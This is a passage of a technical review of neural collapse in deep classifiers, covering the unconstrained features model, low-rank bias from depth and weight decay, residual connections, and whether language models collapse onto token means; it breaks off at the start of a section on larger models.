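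Papyan and colleagues prove that the last two properties follow from the first two if the output weights are the best ones for the given embeddings. With squared error, the best weights are MᵀΣ⁺/C, where Σ is the full covariance and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. When embeddings do not vary within a class, Σ = MMᵀ/C, and the best weights are the pseudoinverse of M. All nonzero singular values of M are equal, so this is a multiple of Mᵀ. They prove the same for cross-entropy, where gradient descent on fixed embeddings leads to the weights with the largest margin. These proofs do not explain why the embeddings of a class coincide or why the means form a simplex frame.

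### The unconstrained features model

Most theoretical work on this question uses the unconstrained features model, which replaces everything below the output layer with a freely adjustable embedding vector for each training example. Training optimises these vectors together with the output weights. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any embeddings for its training set.

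Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analyse the model with cross-entropy and n examples per class. Training minimises

average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖²

where the columns of H are the embeddings. (They also include a bias, but at the optimum it is the same for every class and has no effect.) They prove that if the embeddings have at least C dimensions, every global minimum is a neural collapse. Their proof uses a series of lower bounds, but a symmetry argument gives the main idea.

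When the output weights are fixed, the loss is the same function of the embedding for every example in a class. Cross-entropy is convex in the embedding and the penalty on its squared length is strictly convex, so this function has a single minimum. Minimizing the loss therefore gives every example in the class the same embedding.

This leaves C distinct embeddings, and the outputs form a C × C matrix Z with one column per class. As in the two-layer linear network with weight decay, the smallest penalty that can produce a given Z is proportional to its nuclear norm. The problem becomes to minimise

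average cross-entropy + κ · (nuclear norm of Z), with κ = √(nλ_Wλ_H)

Both terms are convex, and renumbering the classes changes neither. Averaging a solution over all possible renumberings therefore gives a matrix that is at least as good, with one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. Cross-entropy depends only on the difference t between these two values, so we can shift both together to lower the nuclear norm. It is lowest when each column adds up to zero, which removes one singular value and leaves the other C − 1 equal to t. The result is

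Z = t(I − J/C)

where J is a matrix of ones. Up to scale, these are the inner products between the vectors of a simplex frame. The penalty divides Z evenly between its two factors, so the embeddings and the output weights both take this form.

The best value of t leaves a total probability of (C − 1)κ for the wrong classes. With three classes and κ = 0.01, the output is 3.06 for the correct class and −1.53 for each of the others, which gives the correct class a probability of 98 per cent. When κ reaches 1/C, the best solution is zero. The C − 1 singular values are equal, so a penalty strong enough to remove one removes them all, and the rank falls to zero in a single step. With more than two factors, the penalty is closer to a count of the rank, and in some deep models collapse is no longer optimal.

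For squared error, *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (Tirer and Bruna, 2022) finds a slightly different result that depends on the bias. Without a bias, the target matrix is the identity, and the penalty lowers each of its C equal singular values from 1 to 1 − Cκ. The class means are then perpendicular and use C dimensions. An unpenalised bias fits the average output, which leaves C − 1 dimensions and a simplex frame. Subtracting the overall mean from the perpendicular arrangement also gives a simplex frame, so the two cases differ by only one dimension.

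Tirer and Bruna also note that without a penalty, squared error has infinitely many global minima, and gradient descent from random starting points typically ends at one without collapse. So in this model, collapse results from weight decay and is not a separate cause of low rank.

Training still has to find the global minimum. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the embeddings have more than C dimensions, their model has no other local minima. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction. They also trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, and all three reached collapse. The optimiser therefore seems to matter less here than in matrix completion, where low rank depends on the path training takes from small starting weights.

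The model leaves out the inputs, so it cannot represent what makes one classification task harder than another. It also penalises the embeddings directly, whereas weight decay acts on the weights that produce them. Zhu and colleagues reply that small weights keep the embeddings small too, and that both kinds of penalty gave similar results in their experiments. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), practical networks usually come close to collapse without reaching it, and the model leaves out the reasons they fall short. The theorem also requires classes of equal size and at least as many dimensions as classes, conditions that next-token prediction usually does not meet. The model cannot describe how collapse develops with depth because it has only one layer of embeddings.

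### A proof for whole networks

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) analyses the training of a complete network instead of treating the embeddings as free variables. The network ends in at least two linear layers, and gradient descent minimises its squared error with weight decay.

Suppose the network fits its training data almost exactly. Two examples of the same class then have nearly the same output, so their embeddings can differ only in directions that the output weights W map to zero. Let V be the weight matrix just before W. The embeddings are outputs of V, so they lie in the span of its columns. Weight decay balances the two layers so that WᵀW = VVᵀ, which means that W maps no nonzero vector in this span to zero. The two embeddings must therefore nearly coincide.

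In the proof that training reaches this state, the loss first falls exponentially to a level that depends on the strength of weight decay, λ. Decay then removes the imbalance between the linear layers, which takes time proportional to 1/λ. The assumptions are demanding. The first layer needs at least as many neurons as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10), and from the second layer on, no layer may be wider than the one before. The activation function must be smooth with a slope that stays above some positive number, which excludes ReLU. The starting weights must be small in the second layer and large elsewhere.

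The result for the angles between class means is weaker because it requires a limit on the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the product of all the linear layers. Balance spreads this ratio evenly over the layers, so a total ratio of 16 means a ratio of 4 in each of two linear layers, or 1.41 in each of eight. With more linear layers, W comes closer to stretching all the directions it uses by the same amount, and the class means come closer to perpendicular. Jacot and colleagues establish such a limit for global minima and for solutions that remain stable at high learning rates, but not for gradient descent in general.

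Their experiments with a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. Adding linear layers improved the angles in the last layer and had little effect on the variation within classes. Most practical classifiers have only one linear layer at the end, so the theorem does not cover them. The argument might extend to some of them, because the nonlinear layers in deeper networks were better balanced and behaved more linearly. But the last nonlinear layers always relied heavily on ReLU.

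### Collapse in earlier layers

In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) measured all four properties layer by layer in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNets, on four data sets with ten classes each. They called a layer collapsed if variation within classes made up less than about 20 per cent of the total variance. From a certain depth on, every layer was collapsed; in ten-layer fully connected networks, these were layers 7 to 10. The class means came closest to a simplex frame near the output. In the collapsed layers of the fully connected networks and ResNets, the ten largest singular values of the weight matrix were nearly equal and far larger than the rest.

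A layer can meet the 20 per cent standard and still use many dimensions. For example, a layer of 512 neurons could have 80 per cent of its variance spread evenly over nine directions and 20 per cent spread evenly over the other 503. Its effective rank would be about 360 when computed from singular values, or 33 when computed from their squares. Real variation within classes is probably less evenly spread, but meeting the standard does not by itself show that a layer uses few dimensions.

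Rangamani and colleagues also replaced the late layers with fixed matrices based on simplex frames and trained only the layers below. Fixing layers 7 to 10 did not reduce accuracy, but fixing earlier layers did. For a hidden layer of width N, the fixed matrix was a multiple of I − J/N, which subtracts the average over all neurons from each one and rescales the result. The experiment shows that the network needed little further processing in its late layers, but not that those layers needed to compress the activations.

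Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that the properties of neural collapse develop at different depths. They studied a six-layer fully connected network with 4,096 neurons per layer, a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 on five data sets. Variation within classes fell over the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept improving up to the last layer. For MNIST and the SVHN house numbers, picking the class with the nearest mean in a fairly early layer gave the same answers as the whole network. For CIFAR-100, the answers matched only in the final layers.

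CIFAR-100 was also an exception in that variation within its classes did not clearly fall during training. The weight decay in these runs was 0.00001, one fiftieth of what Papyan and colleagues used on the same data set. The low weight decay may have contributed, although the other data sets showed collapse with the same setting.

He and Su described a more regular pattern in 2022. A measure of how poorly the classes are separated shrinks by a roughly constant factor from one layer to the next, as *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) summarises their result. If each layer halved it, ten layers would reduce it about a thousandfold. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) derives a decline at least this fast for deep linear networks, under conditions that include balance between the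 layers. Parker and colleagues observed a levelling-off that does not fit this pattern, so it is not a general law for nonlinear networks.

If the late layers mostly compress, a network should perform well without them. To test this, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in every layer. They counted a layer as compressing if its ratio had fallen since the first pass through the data. Once the set of compressing layers had not changed for 15 passes, they replaced the compressing layers at the end of the network with a single linear output layer and continued training. They made this change after 7.9 to 52 per cent of the planned training.

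Across 21 combinations of network and data set, this removed 35.2 to 94.2 per cent of the parameters while keeping accuracy comparable to that of the full networks. Among seven methods, the shortened networks had the best average rank, 1.86, compared with 2.86 for full training, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shortened networks with a fixed simplex frame as the output layer ranked last, averaging 6.48. Zhu and colleagues had found that fixing the output weights this way in a full ResNet did not reduce accuracy. The results may differ because the full network has enough layers to align its embeddings with the frame, while the shortened one does not.

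A similar pattern appears in networks that predict numbers instead of classes. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that activations in some layers below the last one lie in a subspace with as many dimensions as the target.

### New inputs and new tasks

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse comes with better performance on new images. Between the point of zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and data set, with a median change of 0.35 percentage points. Here are some of the results:

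| Data set | Network | Test accuracy at zero training error | Test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet | 99.32% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 88.72% | 89.44% |
| STL-10 | DenseNet | 67.79% | 70.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 77.19% | 76.56% |
| ImageNet | DenseNet | 65.04% | 62.38% |

All three declines occurred on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the data sets with the most classes. The comparison favours the end of training because Papyan and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the best final test result. Collapse also did not necessarily cause the gains that occurred during the same period.

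Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that collapse is mainly a result of fitting the training data. They define two ways it could extend to new inputs. In weak test collapse, every new input lands on one of C points. In strong test collapse, each lands on the point for its most probable class. The strong form is unrealistic because it would have to hold for training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten examples would contain the best possible classifier.

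In experiments on five image data sets, Hui and colleagues found that variation within classes did not vanish on test images in any setting, even where it nearly vanished on training images. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images reduced the variation on test images but increased it on training images. They expect the increase on training images to disappear with unlimited training.

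Other results support the view that collapse and good performance are separate. Zhu and colleagues found collapse in networks trained on random labels, which have no pattern that could carry over to new data. Sciandra and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Ting Han and colleagues that networks can generalise without collapse.

One of the four properties, the nearest-mean rule, does extend to new inputs. Papyan and colleagues measured it on test images and found that the networks' choices agreed with it more and more as training went on. Galanti, György and Hutter examined variation on test examples in their 2021 work on transfer learning. Hui and colleagues respond that this was not collapse by their definition, which requires the variation to vanish with a fixed number of training examples. They therefore disagree partly about whether reduced variation counts as collapse.

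Collapse can also remove information that a later task needs. Suppose a network learns to distinguish two groups of five classes each, and each group's inputs collapse onto a single point. A classifier that uses these embeddings cannot tell the five classes within a group apart, so its accuracy on the ten classes cannot exceed 20 per cent.

Hui and colleagues tested a milder version of this. They trained networks to separate odd digits from even ones, or animals from objects, and then fine-tuned all the weights to recognise the individual classes. Networks saved when collapse was stronger were less accurate after fine-tuning. But stronger collapse generally goes with longer training, so the experiment does not separate the effect of collapse from that of training length.

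Embeddings of new inputs can scatter around the class means and still use few dimensions. In the networks that Jacot and colleagues analysed, every embedding is an output of the matrix V, whose columns span at most C dimensions once the last two layers are balanced. This limit applies to all inputs, even those on which the classes do not collapse to points. Hui and colleagues measured how much the embeddings of test images vary, but not in which directions, so their results do not show whether test embeddings in ordinary classifiers use more dimensions than training embeddings.

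## Whether deep classifiers end in neural collapse or at still lower rank

Neural collapse and low-rank bias both predict that a ten-class network with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer will use only a few of the 512 dimensions, but they differ on how many. A collapsed classifier with C classes uses C − 1 dimensions equally, or nine in this case. The low-rank bias from depth and weight decay favors even fewer dimensions if they can still separate the classes.

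Two dimensions are enough to classify ten classes correctly. If the ten class means are spaced evenly around a circle and the same ten vectors are used as output weights, each mean has a larger inner product with its own vector than with the other nine. One dimension is too few for more than two classes unless the output layer has biases, because only the classes with the largest and smallest output weights can have the highest score. Neighbouring means on the circle are only 36 degrees apart, however, compared with 96.4 degrees in a simplex frame.

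### More layers above the free features

In the unconstrained features model, a single weight matrix turns the free embeddings into outputs, and collapse is the best solution. The deep unconstrained features model has L weight matrices above the free embeddings, and weight decay penalises all L + 1 factors. It represents a network with a flexible lower part, such as a ResNet, and a head of L fully connected layers on top. In deep neural collapse, every layer of the head collapses.

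The extra factors bring the factorisation penalty closer to a count of the rank, so a solution with C − 1 equal singular values incurs a large penalty.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias*, studied this model with squared error and a ReLU between the layers. They proved that deep neural collapse is not optimal with three weight matrices and at least ten classes, or with four or more matrices and at least six classes. In numerical experiments, they found solutions better than collapse starting at seven classes with three matrices and at three classes with four. Earlier work had shown that collapse is optimal with two matrices or with two classes. Their model has no biases, so collapse uses C dimensions instead of C − 1.

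The proof constructs a better solution from a graph. For ten classes, the graph has five points and a line between every pair, which gives ten lines, one for each class. In the middle layers, each class mean has five coordinates, one per point, with a 1 at the two ends of the class's line and a 0 elsewhere. For example, the class on the line between points 1 and 2 has the mean (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The ten means span only five dimensions, and ReLU leaves them unchanged because no coordinate is negative.

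To fit the targets under squared error, the network needs ten linearly independent outputs, so it has to recover the missing dimensions. It does so at the last ReLU. The last hidden layer has one neuron for each pair of points, which adds up the five coordinates with weight −1 on its own two points and +1 on the other three. The neuron for points 1 and 2 responds as follows:

| Line of the class | Preactivation | After ReLU |
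|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1–3 (shares one point) | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 (shares no point) | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron is therefore active for exactly three classes. The preactivations of this layer have rank 5, but the activations have rank 10, and a linear output layer can turn them into the ten targets.

With r points there are r(r − 1)/2 classes, so the rank of the middle layers grows roughly as the square root of 2C. It is 5 for ten classes and 45 for 990. The advantage over collapse also grows with the number of classes. As long as collapse fits the data reasonably well, the ratio of the lower-rank solution's loss to that of collapse is at most of order C^(−(L−3)/(2L+2)). With five matrices the exponent is −1/6, so multiplying the number of classes by 64 would halve this bound.

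Low-rank bias conflicts with neural collapse only over how the class means are arranged. Súkeník and colleagues prove that at every optimum, all examples of a class still share one activation in the last hidden layer. Variation within a class adds dimensions without improving the fit, so low-rank bias should eliminate it too.

Gradient descent does find such solutions. In ten runs of the model with ten classes and four matrices, the loss ended below that of collapse, and the middle layers had ranks from 5 to 8. A few runs reached the graph solution. The researchers then attached a four-layer head to a ResNet-20 and trained it on CIFAR-10. As in the model, they penalised only the head and its input features. The class means had rank 5 or 6.

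They also trained networks with a five-layer head, applying weight decay to the whole network in the ordinary way. The class means in the head's third layer had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. But the weight decay was unusually strong, at 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for MNIST, whereas Papyan and colleagues had used 0.0005 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the class means lost rank only under strong decay. The experiment shows that collapse can fail in a real network, but not that it usually does.

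### Pairs of classes under cross-entropy

Most classifiers use cross-entropy instead of squared error. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, obtained a similar result for this loss, mainly with linear layers. Their alternative to collapse is simpler than the graph and groups the classes into pairs. The two class means in each pair point in opposite directions, and different pairs are perpendicular, so ten classes need five dimensions.

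Suppose that in both solutions the correct output leads the next highest by 1. Under collapse, it leads every wrong output by 1. With pairs, it leads the partner's output by 2 and the others by 1, so the pairs fit the data slightly better. The output matrix has C − 1 singular values of 1 under collapse, and C/2 singular values of 2 with pairs. The factorisation cost gives the smallest sum of squared weights for each:

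collapse: (L + 1)(C − 1)

pairs: (L + 1)(C/2) · 2^(2/(L+1))

Here are the costs for ten classes, with the circle for comparison:

| Weight matrices L | Collapse (rank 9) | Pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 20 | 104.7 |
| 2 | 27 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| 3 | 36 | 28.3 | 40.9 |
| 10 | 99 | 62.4 | 39.8 |

With one matrix, collapse has the smallest weight penalty. Pairs have a smaller penalty than collapse when there are two matrices and at least six classes, or three or more matrices and at least four classes. These are the conditions in Garrod and Keating's theorem. The circle has to be very large to give its closely spaced class means the same margin, so it doesn't have the smallest penalty of the three until L = 5.

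They also prove that in a deep enough model, any arrangement of higher rank is worse than one with the minimum rank. At the global optimum, all but two of the singular values shrink exponentially in L relative to the size of the output matrix. This requires weight decay to weaken faster than 1/L as layers are added. If decay stays constant, the penalty for passing any signal through all the layers eventually exceeds the improvement in fit, and the best network outputs zero.

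With ReLU between the layers, their proof requires at least five matrices and ten classes, or four matrices and more than 16 classes. It also requires a technical assumption about how ReLU changes the average of the class means. They tested a ResNet-20 on real images, with a linear head of three matrices, penalised as in the model. After training, only 4 singular values exceeded 10⁻⁶ on MNIST and 3 on CIFAR-10.

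### Why collapse persists

Papyan and colleagues and many others have observed collapse, which is puzzling if it is not optimal. Garrod and Keating explain this by the shape of the loss surface. When weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions are stationary points at which the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. Gradient descent that arrives near one may stay there, even though better solutions exist.

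As weight decay goes to zero, the difference in loss between neural collapse and the best solution disappears, because any arrangement that classifies the data correctly can reach a loss close to zero by scaling up its weights.

Greater width also favours collapse. A solution of rank r occupies r directions in each hidden layer, and in a wide layer the number of independent ways to rotate these directions grows roughly as r times the width. The set of weight settings that produce collapse therefore has more dimensions than the set for any lower rank r, by a factor that approaches (C − 1)/r as the width grows. For ten classes, this factor approaches 1.8 when collapse is compared with the pairs.

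This is a volume argument like that of Huh and colleagues, but it points towards higher rank. The two are compatible because theirs concerns depth and this one concerns width, and depth and width also had opposite effects in the guess-and-check experiments. Neither argument fully explains training, since a larger set of solutions need not attract more starting points. Garrod and Keating call their argument heuristic.

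The experiments agree with the prediction, whatever the cause. In their linear model, collapse became more frequent with greater width and weaker decay. Súkeník and colleagues found the same with ReLU. Oddly, the wider ReLU networks ended at a higher training loss because they collapsed more often.

### Low rank without weight decay

Both studies penalised the weights, so weight decay could have caused the low rank. In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod and Keating, with Christos Thrampoulidis, removed the penalty and studied the linear model with cross-entropy and gradient flow.

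Without a penalty, the weights grow without limit, as they do under the logistic loss. Their direction approaches a stationary point of a similar problem, minimizing the sum of squared weights while giving every correct output a lead of at least 1. The table above gives this sum, so the comparison between collapse and pairs holds under the same conditions on L and C. Collapse is still a local optimum, but not the global one.

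The paper concludes that depth alone makes collapse suboptimal, which is true in the sense that the result doesn't require added weight decay. But the theorem depends on cross-entropy, which acts much like weight decay over long training. The result would not follow for squared error without a penalty, where the weights can stop growing as soon as the network fits the targets.

A comparison of norms shows what low rank gains. Scale each of the L + 1 factors to Frobenius norm 1, and suppose each has r equal singular values. Each singular value is then 1/√r, and those of the product are r^(−(L+1)/2). There are r of them, so the product has norm

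√r · r^(−(L+1)/2) = r^(−L/2)

For ten classes and L = 3, collapse has r = 9 and a norm of 1/27, or 0.037, while a rank-2 solution has a norm of 0.354. With weights of the same size, collapse therefore produces outputs only about a tenth as large. This is because each multiplication loses more of the norm when the matrices spread it over many directions.

But classification also depends on the correct output's lead over the others. Per unit of norm, this lead is 0.333 under collapse and 0.027 for ten means on a circle. Multiplying by the norms gives a lead of 0.0123 for collapse and 0.0095 for the circle, so collapse beats rank 2 at this depth even though the circle's norm is about ten times larger. The pairs beat both, with a lead of 0.020. The advantage of low rank in norm grows exponentially with depth, and the circle overtakes collapse at L = 4.

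Neural collapse separates the class means by the largest possible angles. Low-rank arrangements have smaller angles but place the means further from the origin, so the distances between means can still be larger than under collapse. These arrangements make the network more confident in its predictions without making the classes easier to tell apart by direction.

*The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that, in the limit of infinite depth, the best arrangement spaces the class means evenly around a circle. The proof compares only solutions in which each class has a single embedding, all embeddings have equal length, and the output matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. In simulations with ten weight matrices, every run that converged to rank 2 ended with evenly spaced class means.

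The circle belongs to a family called softmax codes. Jiang and colleagues introduced them in 2023 as the arrangements with the largest margin when the last hidden layer has fewer than C − 1 neurons, too few for a simplex frame. A deep network can apparently converge to such an arrangement even when its layers are wide enough for a simplex frame. In simulations, networks with four weight matrices that converged to rank r had almost the same normalised margin as networks with one weight matrix and a layer only r neurons wide. These simulations used a little weight decay for the first two thirds of training to speed up convergence, so they do not isolate the effect of depth.

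### The path out of the origin

The theory of the final direction describes very long training, since convergence can be as slow as 1/log t, and practical training may stop well before then. Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that under cross-entropy alone, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance never fell below 0.076 in 600 passes through the data, although the network classified every training example correctly from the tenth pass on. Switching to squared error brought the ratio below 0.01 in standard ReLU networks. Early training may therefore matter more than the eventual optimum.

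Under the growth equation with L + 1 factors, each singular value a of the output matrix grows at a rate proportional to a^(2L/(L+1)) times the pull of the data. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* follows this growth from a special starting point from which the singular vectors never rotate. This analysis requires the number of classes to be a power of two.

Two effects compete. A larger singular value grows faster, which widens the gap to the others. But as it grows, the network fits that part of the data better and the pull weakens, which narrows the gap. With L = 1, relative growth depends only on the pull, so the singular values even out and the network collapses. With more matrices, the narrowing effect wins near collapse only after the correct output leads the others by more than

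C(L − 1)/(L + 1)

For 16 classes and L = 3, this is a lead of 8, at which the network already gives the correct class a probability of 99.5 per cent. Until the lead is that large, collapse is unstable, and small inequalities between the singular values grow.

By the time neural collapse becomes stable, the network may already be heading for a lower-rank arrangement. Suppose the eight singular values that make up the pair arrangement start out equal, and the remaining seven start out equal but smaller. If the ratio between the two groups exceeds (16/14)^((L+1)/(L−1)), it grows without limit and the network ends with its classes in pairs. This threshold is about 1.31 for L = 3 and 1.49 for L = 2. In simulations from small random weights, a few singular values likewise outgrew the rest while the outputs were still tiny.

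This analysis also gives a better explanation of why width favours collapse. A wide Gaussian weight matrix nearly preserves lengths and angles, so a product of several passes the error signal on without favouring any direction. When the outputs are close to zero, the network gives every class a probability of 1/C, and the error signal is the difference between the labels and these equal probabilities. For one example per class, that difference is

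I − J/C

where J is again the matrix of ones. It is the output matrix of a collapsed network, up to scale. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves that in the limit of infinite width and very small weights, the outputs start to move in exactly this direction.

All C − 1 singular values then begin to grow at nearly the same rate. The instability remains but has only tiny differences to amplify, so the network can reach the region where collapse is stable before those differences become large. In simulations with ten classes and L = 3, wider networks did end at a higher effective rank. Unlike the dimension-counting argument, this explanation concerns the path of training, and it doesn't require weight decay.

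### ResNet-20 and test accuracy

To test the theory on images, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis trained ResNet-20 networks with a fully connected ReLU head on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without weight decay. They trained for 4,000 passes on MNIST and 5,000 on CIFAR-10, continuing long after the networks had fitted their training data. With a single weight matrix in the head, the effective rank of the average outputs was about 9, as in neural collapse. In heads 50 neurons wide, the rank fell as the number of matrices increased to 8, and it fell more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. With three matrices, widening the head from 50 to 200 neurons generally raised the rank on both data sets.

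These are effective ranks of the outputs, which can differ considerably from those of the hidden activations. In the graph solution, the middle layers have rank 5 while the outputs have rank 10, so measuring only the outputs would not reveal the middle layers' lower rank.

Among 45 of the MNIST networks, those with lower effective rank tended to have worse test accuracy. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* attributes this to smaller margins, meaning that low-rank solutions separate the classes less well for outputs of a given size.

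However, the theory does not settle whether low-rank solutions should do worse on new images, because that depends on which of the two margins matters. In deep networks, low-rank solutions have the larger margin relative to the size of the *weights*, which is why training favors them. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank either, since the researchers lowered rank by making the head deeper or narrower, and both changes could affect accuracy in other ways. The relationship between rank and accuracy also had exceptions, as an untrained network can have a high effective rank and still classify badly.

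This need not contradict Huh and colleagues, who attributed the higher accuracy of networks with extra linear layers to their lower rank, because the two studies covered different parts of the range.

Huh and colleagues measured the embeddings of individual inputs, which vary within classes as well as between them. Reducing the rank of these embeddings can remove variation unrelated to the class. Garrod and colleagues measured the average output of each class, which leaves out variation within classes. Their networks started from at most nine or ten useful dimensions, and losing any of these pushes the classes closer together. So lowering the rank could help until it reaches what the task needs, and hurt after that. In the regression experiments of Huh and colleagues, the benefit of depth depended on the rank of the task, which fits this reading.

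This reconciliation is plausible but untested, because neither study measured both kinds of rank in the same networks. It also assumes that rank caused the changes in accuracy. The evidence for that is weak in both studies, and Huh and colleagues gained little by penalising rank directly.

Deep models have several stable solutions, so networks with the same head can end at different ranks when trained from different random starts. Comparing their test accuracy would be a cleaner test because depth and width would stay fixed. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* suggests using low-rank solutions as a control group in this way, since earlier studies mostly compared collapsed networks with the same networks at an earlier stage of training.

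### Residual connections

Papyan and colleagues found collapse mostly in networks with residual connections, and it was weakest in VGG, which has none. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* therefore suggests that these connections may be a major reason collapse is so common.

In the deep unconstrained features model without residual connections, every layer needs weights of size about 1 to pass a signal on, and each direction it passes on adds to the regularization penalty. With residual connections, a layer whose weights are all zero passes on everything. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, point out that the best solution is then to solve the problem as if there were only one weight matrix and set the remaining layers to zero. The extra layers add no penalty, so collapse is optimal again.

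Their main theorem covers complete networks, including the layers that turn inputs into features. The key is that residual layers can share out a large change at almost no cost. Suppose a network has to multiply a number by 4. Ordinary layers with one weight each need a weight of 4^(1/L), while residual layers need only 4^(1/L) − 1, because they already pass on the input. The sums of squared weights are:

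| Layers | Ordinary | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 102.8 | 0.02 |

As depth increases, the penalty on the residual layers goes to zero, leaving only the penalty on the output weights. The network can then place its embeddings almost anywhere with negligible penalty, as the unconstrained features model assumes. For cross-entropy and squared error with balanced classes, Súkeník and colleagues prove that every global optimum approaches collapse as the number of blocks grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the distance from collapse shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the depth.

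The proof needs far more blocks than real networks have, because it uses a separate group of blocks to move each training example to its destination. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would take at least 50,000 blocks. The theorem also assumes that each block has only one weight matrix outside attention. With two, as in the standard transformer, each block multiplies the number by 1 + x², where x is the size of each weight. Multiplying the number by 4 over the whole network then takes weights whose squares add up to about 2.8, however deep the network is. In that case collapse is optimal in the limit only if weight decay in the blocks weakens as depth grows, and for some data sets constant decay prevents it.

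Experiments at realistic depths support the conclusion more directly. Súkeník and colleagues trained residual networks and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews. All three measures of collapse improved with depth, even though gradient descent was not guaranteed to find a global optimum. In the plain heads described above, by contrast, adding layers moved networks away from collapse. The two sets of experiments also differ in normalisation and weight decay, so residual connections may not fully explain the opposite trends.

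Residual connections may also change the training dynamics. *Transforming Rank* (2026) finds that, at the start of training, they keep the rank of the gradient from falling with depth, because the path that skips a block passes on every direction. Scaling up the blocks' contribution makes the rank fall faster. If gradients keep more of their rank, a few directions may be less likely to grow faster than the rest early in training, but measurements on untrained networks cannot show that this leads to neural collapse.

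Residual connections do not remove low-rank bias in every setting. Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, computes the factorisation cost for linear residual networks with an input matrix before the blocks and an output matrix after them, and penalises these two matrices as well. For infinitely many blocks with two matrices each, a singular value σ of the complete network costs

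σ if σ ≤ λ, and λ(1 + ln(σ/λ)) if σ > λ

where λ is the strength of the penalty on the blocks relative to the penalty on the input and output matrices. When λ is large, the cost is the nuclear norm. When λ is small, it is close to a count of the rank. With λ = 0.01, for example, a singular value of 1 costs 0.056 and one of 10 costs 0.079. Most of the cost comes from using a direction at all, because the blocks can amplify it cheaply afterwards.

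This need not contradict the theorem about collapse, because the networks differ. Those of Súkeník and colleagues normalise every embedding to the same length, so the blocks cannot amplify the signal to allow smaller output weights. Their input matrix also carries no penalty. Normalisation and the treatment of the input matrix may therefore matter as much as the residual connections.

Another possible explanation for the prevalence of collapse is the small number of ordinary layers at the end of the network. A standard ResNet has only one fully connected layer after its last block, and collapse is optimal anyway when a single weight matrix follows the features. Low rank appeared when researchers added several layers without residual connections to the same kind of network. Training the added layers with and without residual connections, and changing nothing else, would show which explanation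 is right.

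## Whether language models collapse

A language model is also a classifier. Given a stretch of text, called the context, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token in the model's vocabulary is a class, and a context belongs to the class of the token that actually follows it. If language models collapsed as image classifiers do, all contexts followed by the same token would have the same embedding.

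### Tokens as classes

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which classifiers usually collapse: the number of classes is at most one more than the width of the last hidden layer, the classes are equally large, similar inputs have the same label, and training continues until the loss is close to zero. Language models normally meet none of these conditions.

GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768. A simplex frame of 50,257 vectors would need 50,256 dimensions, and 768 dimensions have room for a frame of only 769. To see how close the token means could come, take C unit vectors in d dimensions and write down the table of cosines between them. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues add up to C. At most d of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least C²/d. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all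 the entries, which gives, for the entries off the diagonal,

average squared cosine ≥ (C − d) / (d(C − 1))

For GPT-2 small this bound is 0.00128, so a typical cosine is at least 0.036 in size, compared with 0.00002 in a simplex frame. The means can still be nearly perpendicular, typically within about two degrees of a right angle. But they reach the bound only if all d eigenvalues are equal, meaning that the means use all 768 dimensions equally.

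After collapse, a ten-class image classifier uses nine dimensions. If GPT-2 small's embeddings collapsed onto evenly spread token means, they would still use all 768 dimensions, so collapse onto token means would not by itself make a language model's embeddings low-rank.

Exact collapse is also incompatible with good predictions whenever one context has several possible continuations. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More than half of its sequences start with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The network computes the embedding before it sees the next token, so this context has the same embedding whatever follows. If all the embeddings for each next token collapsed to a single point, the comma would have to share its point with every other token that can follow the phrase. The network could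 then never tell these tokens apart, in any context.

### Evidence that larger models come closer

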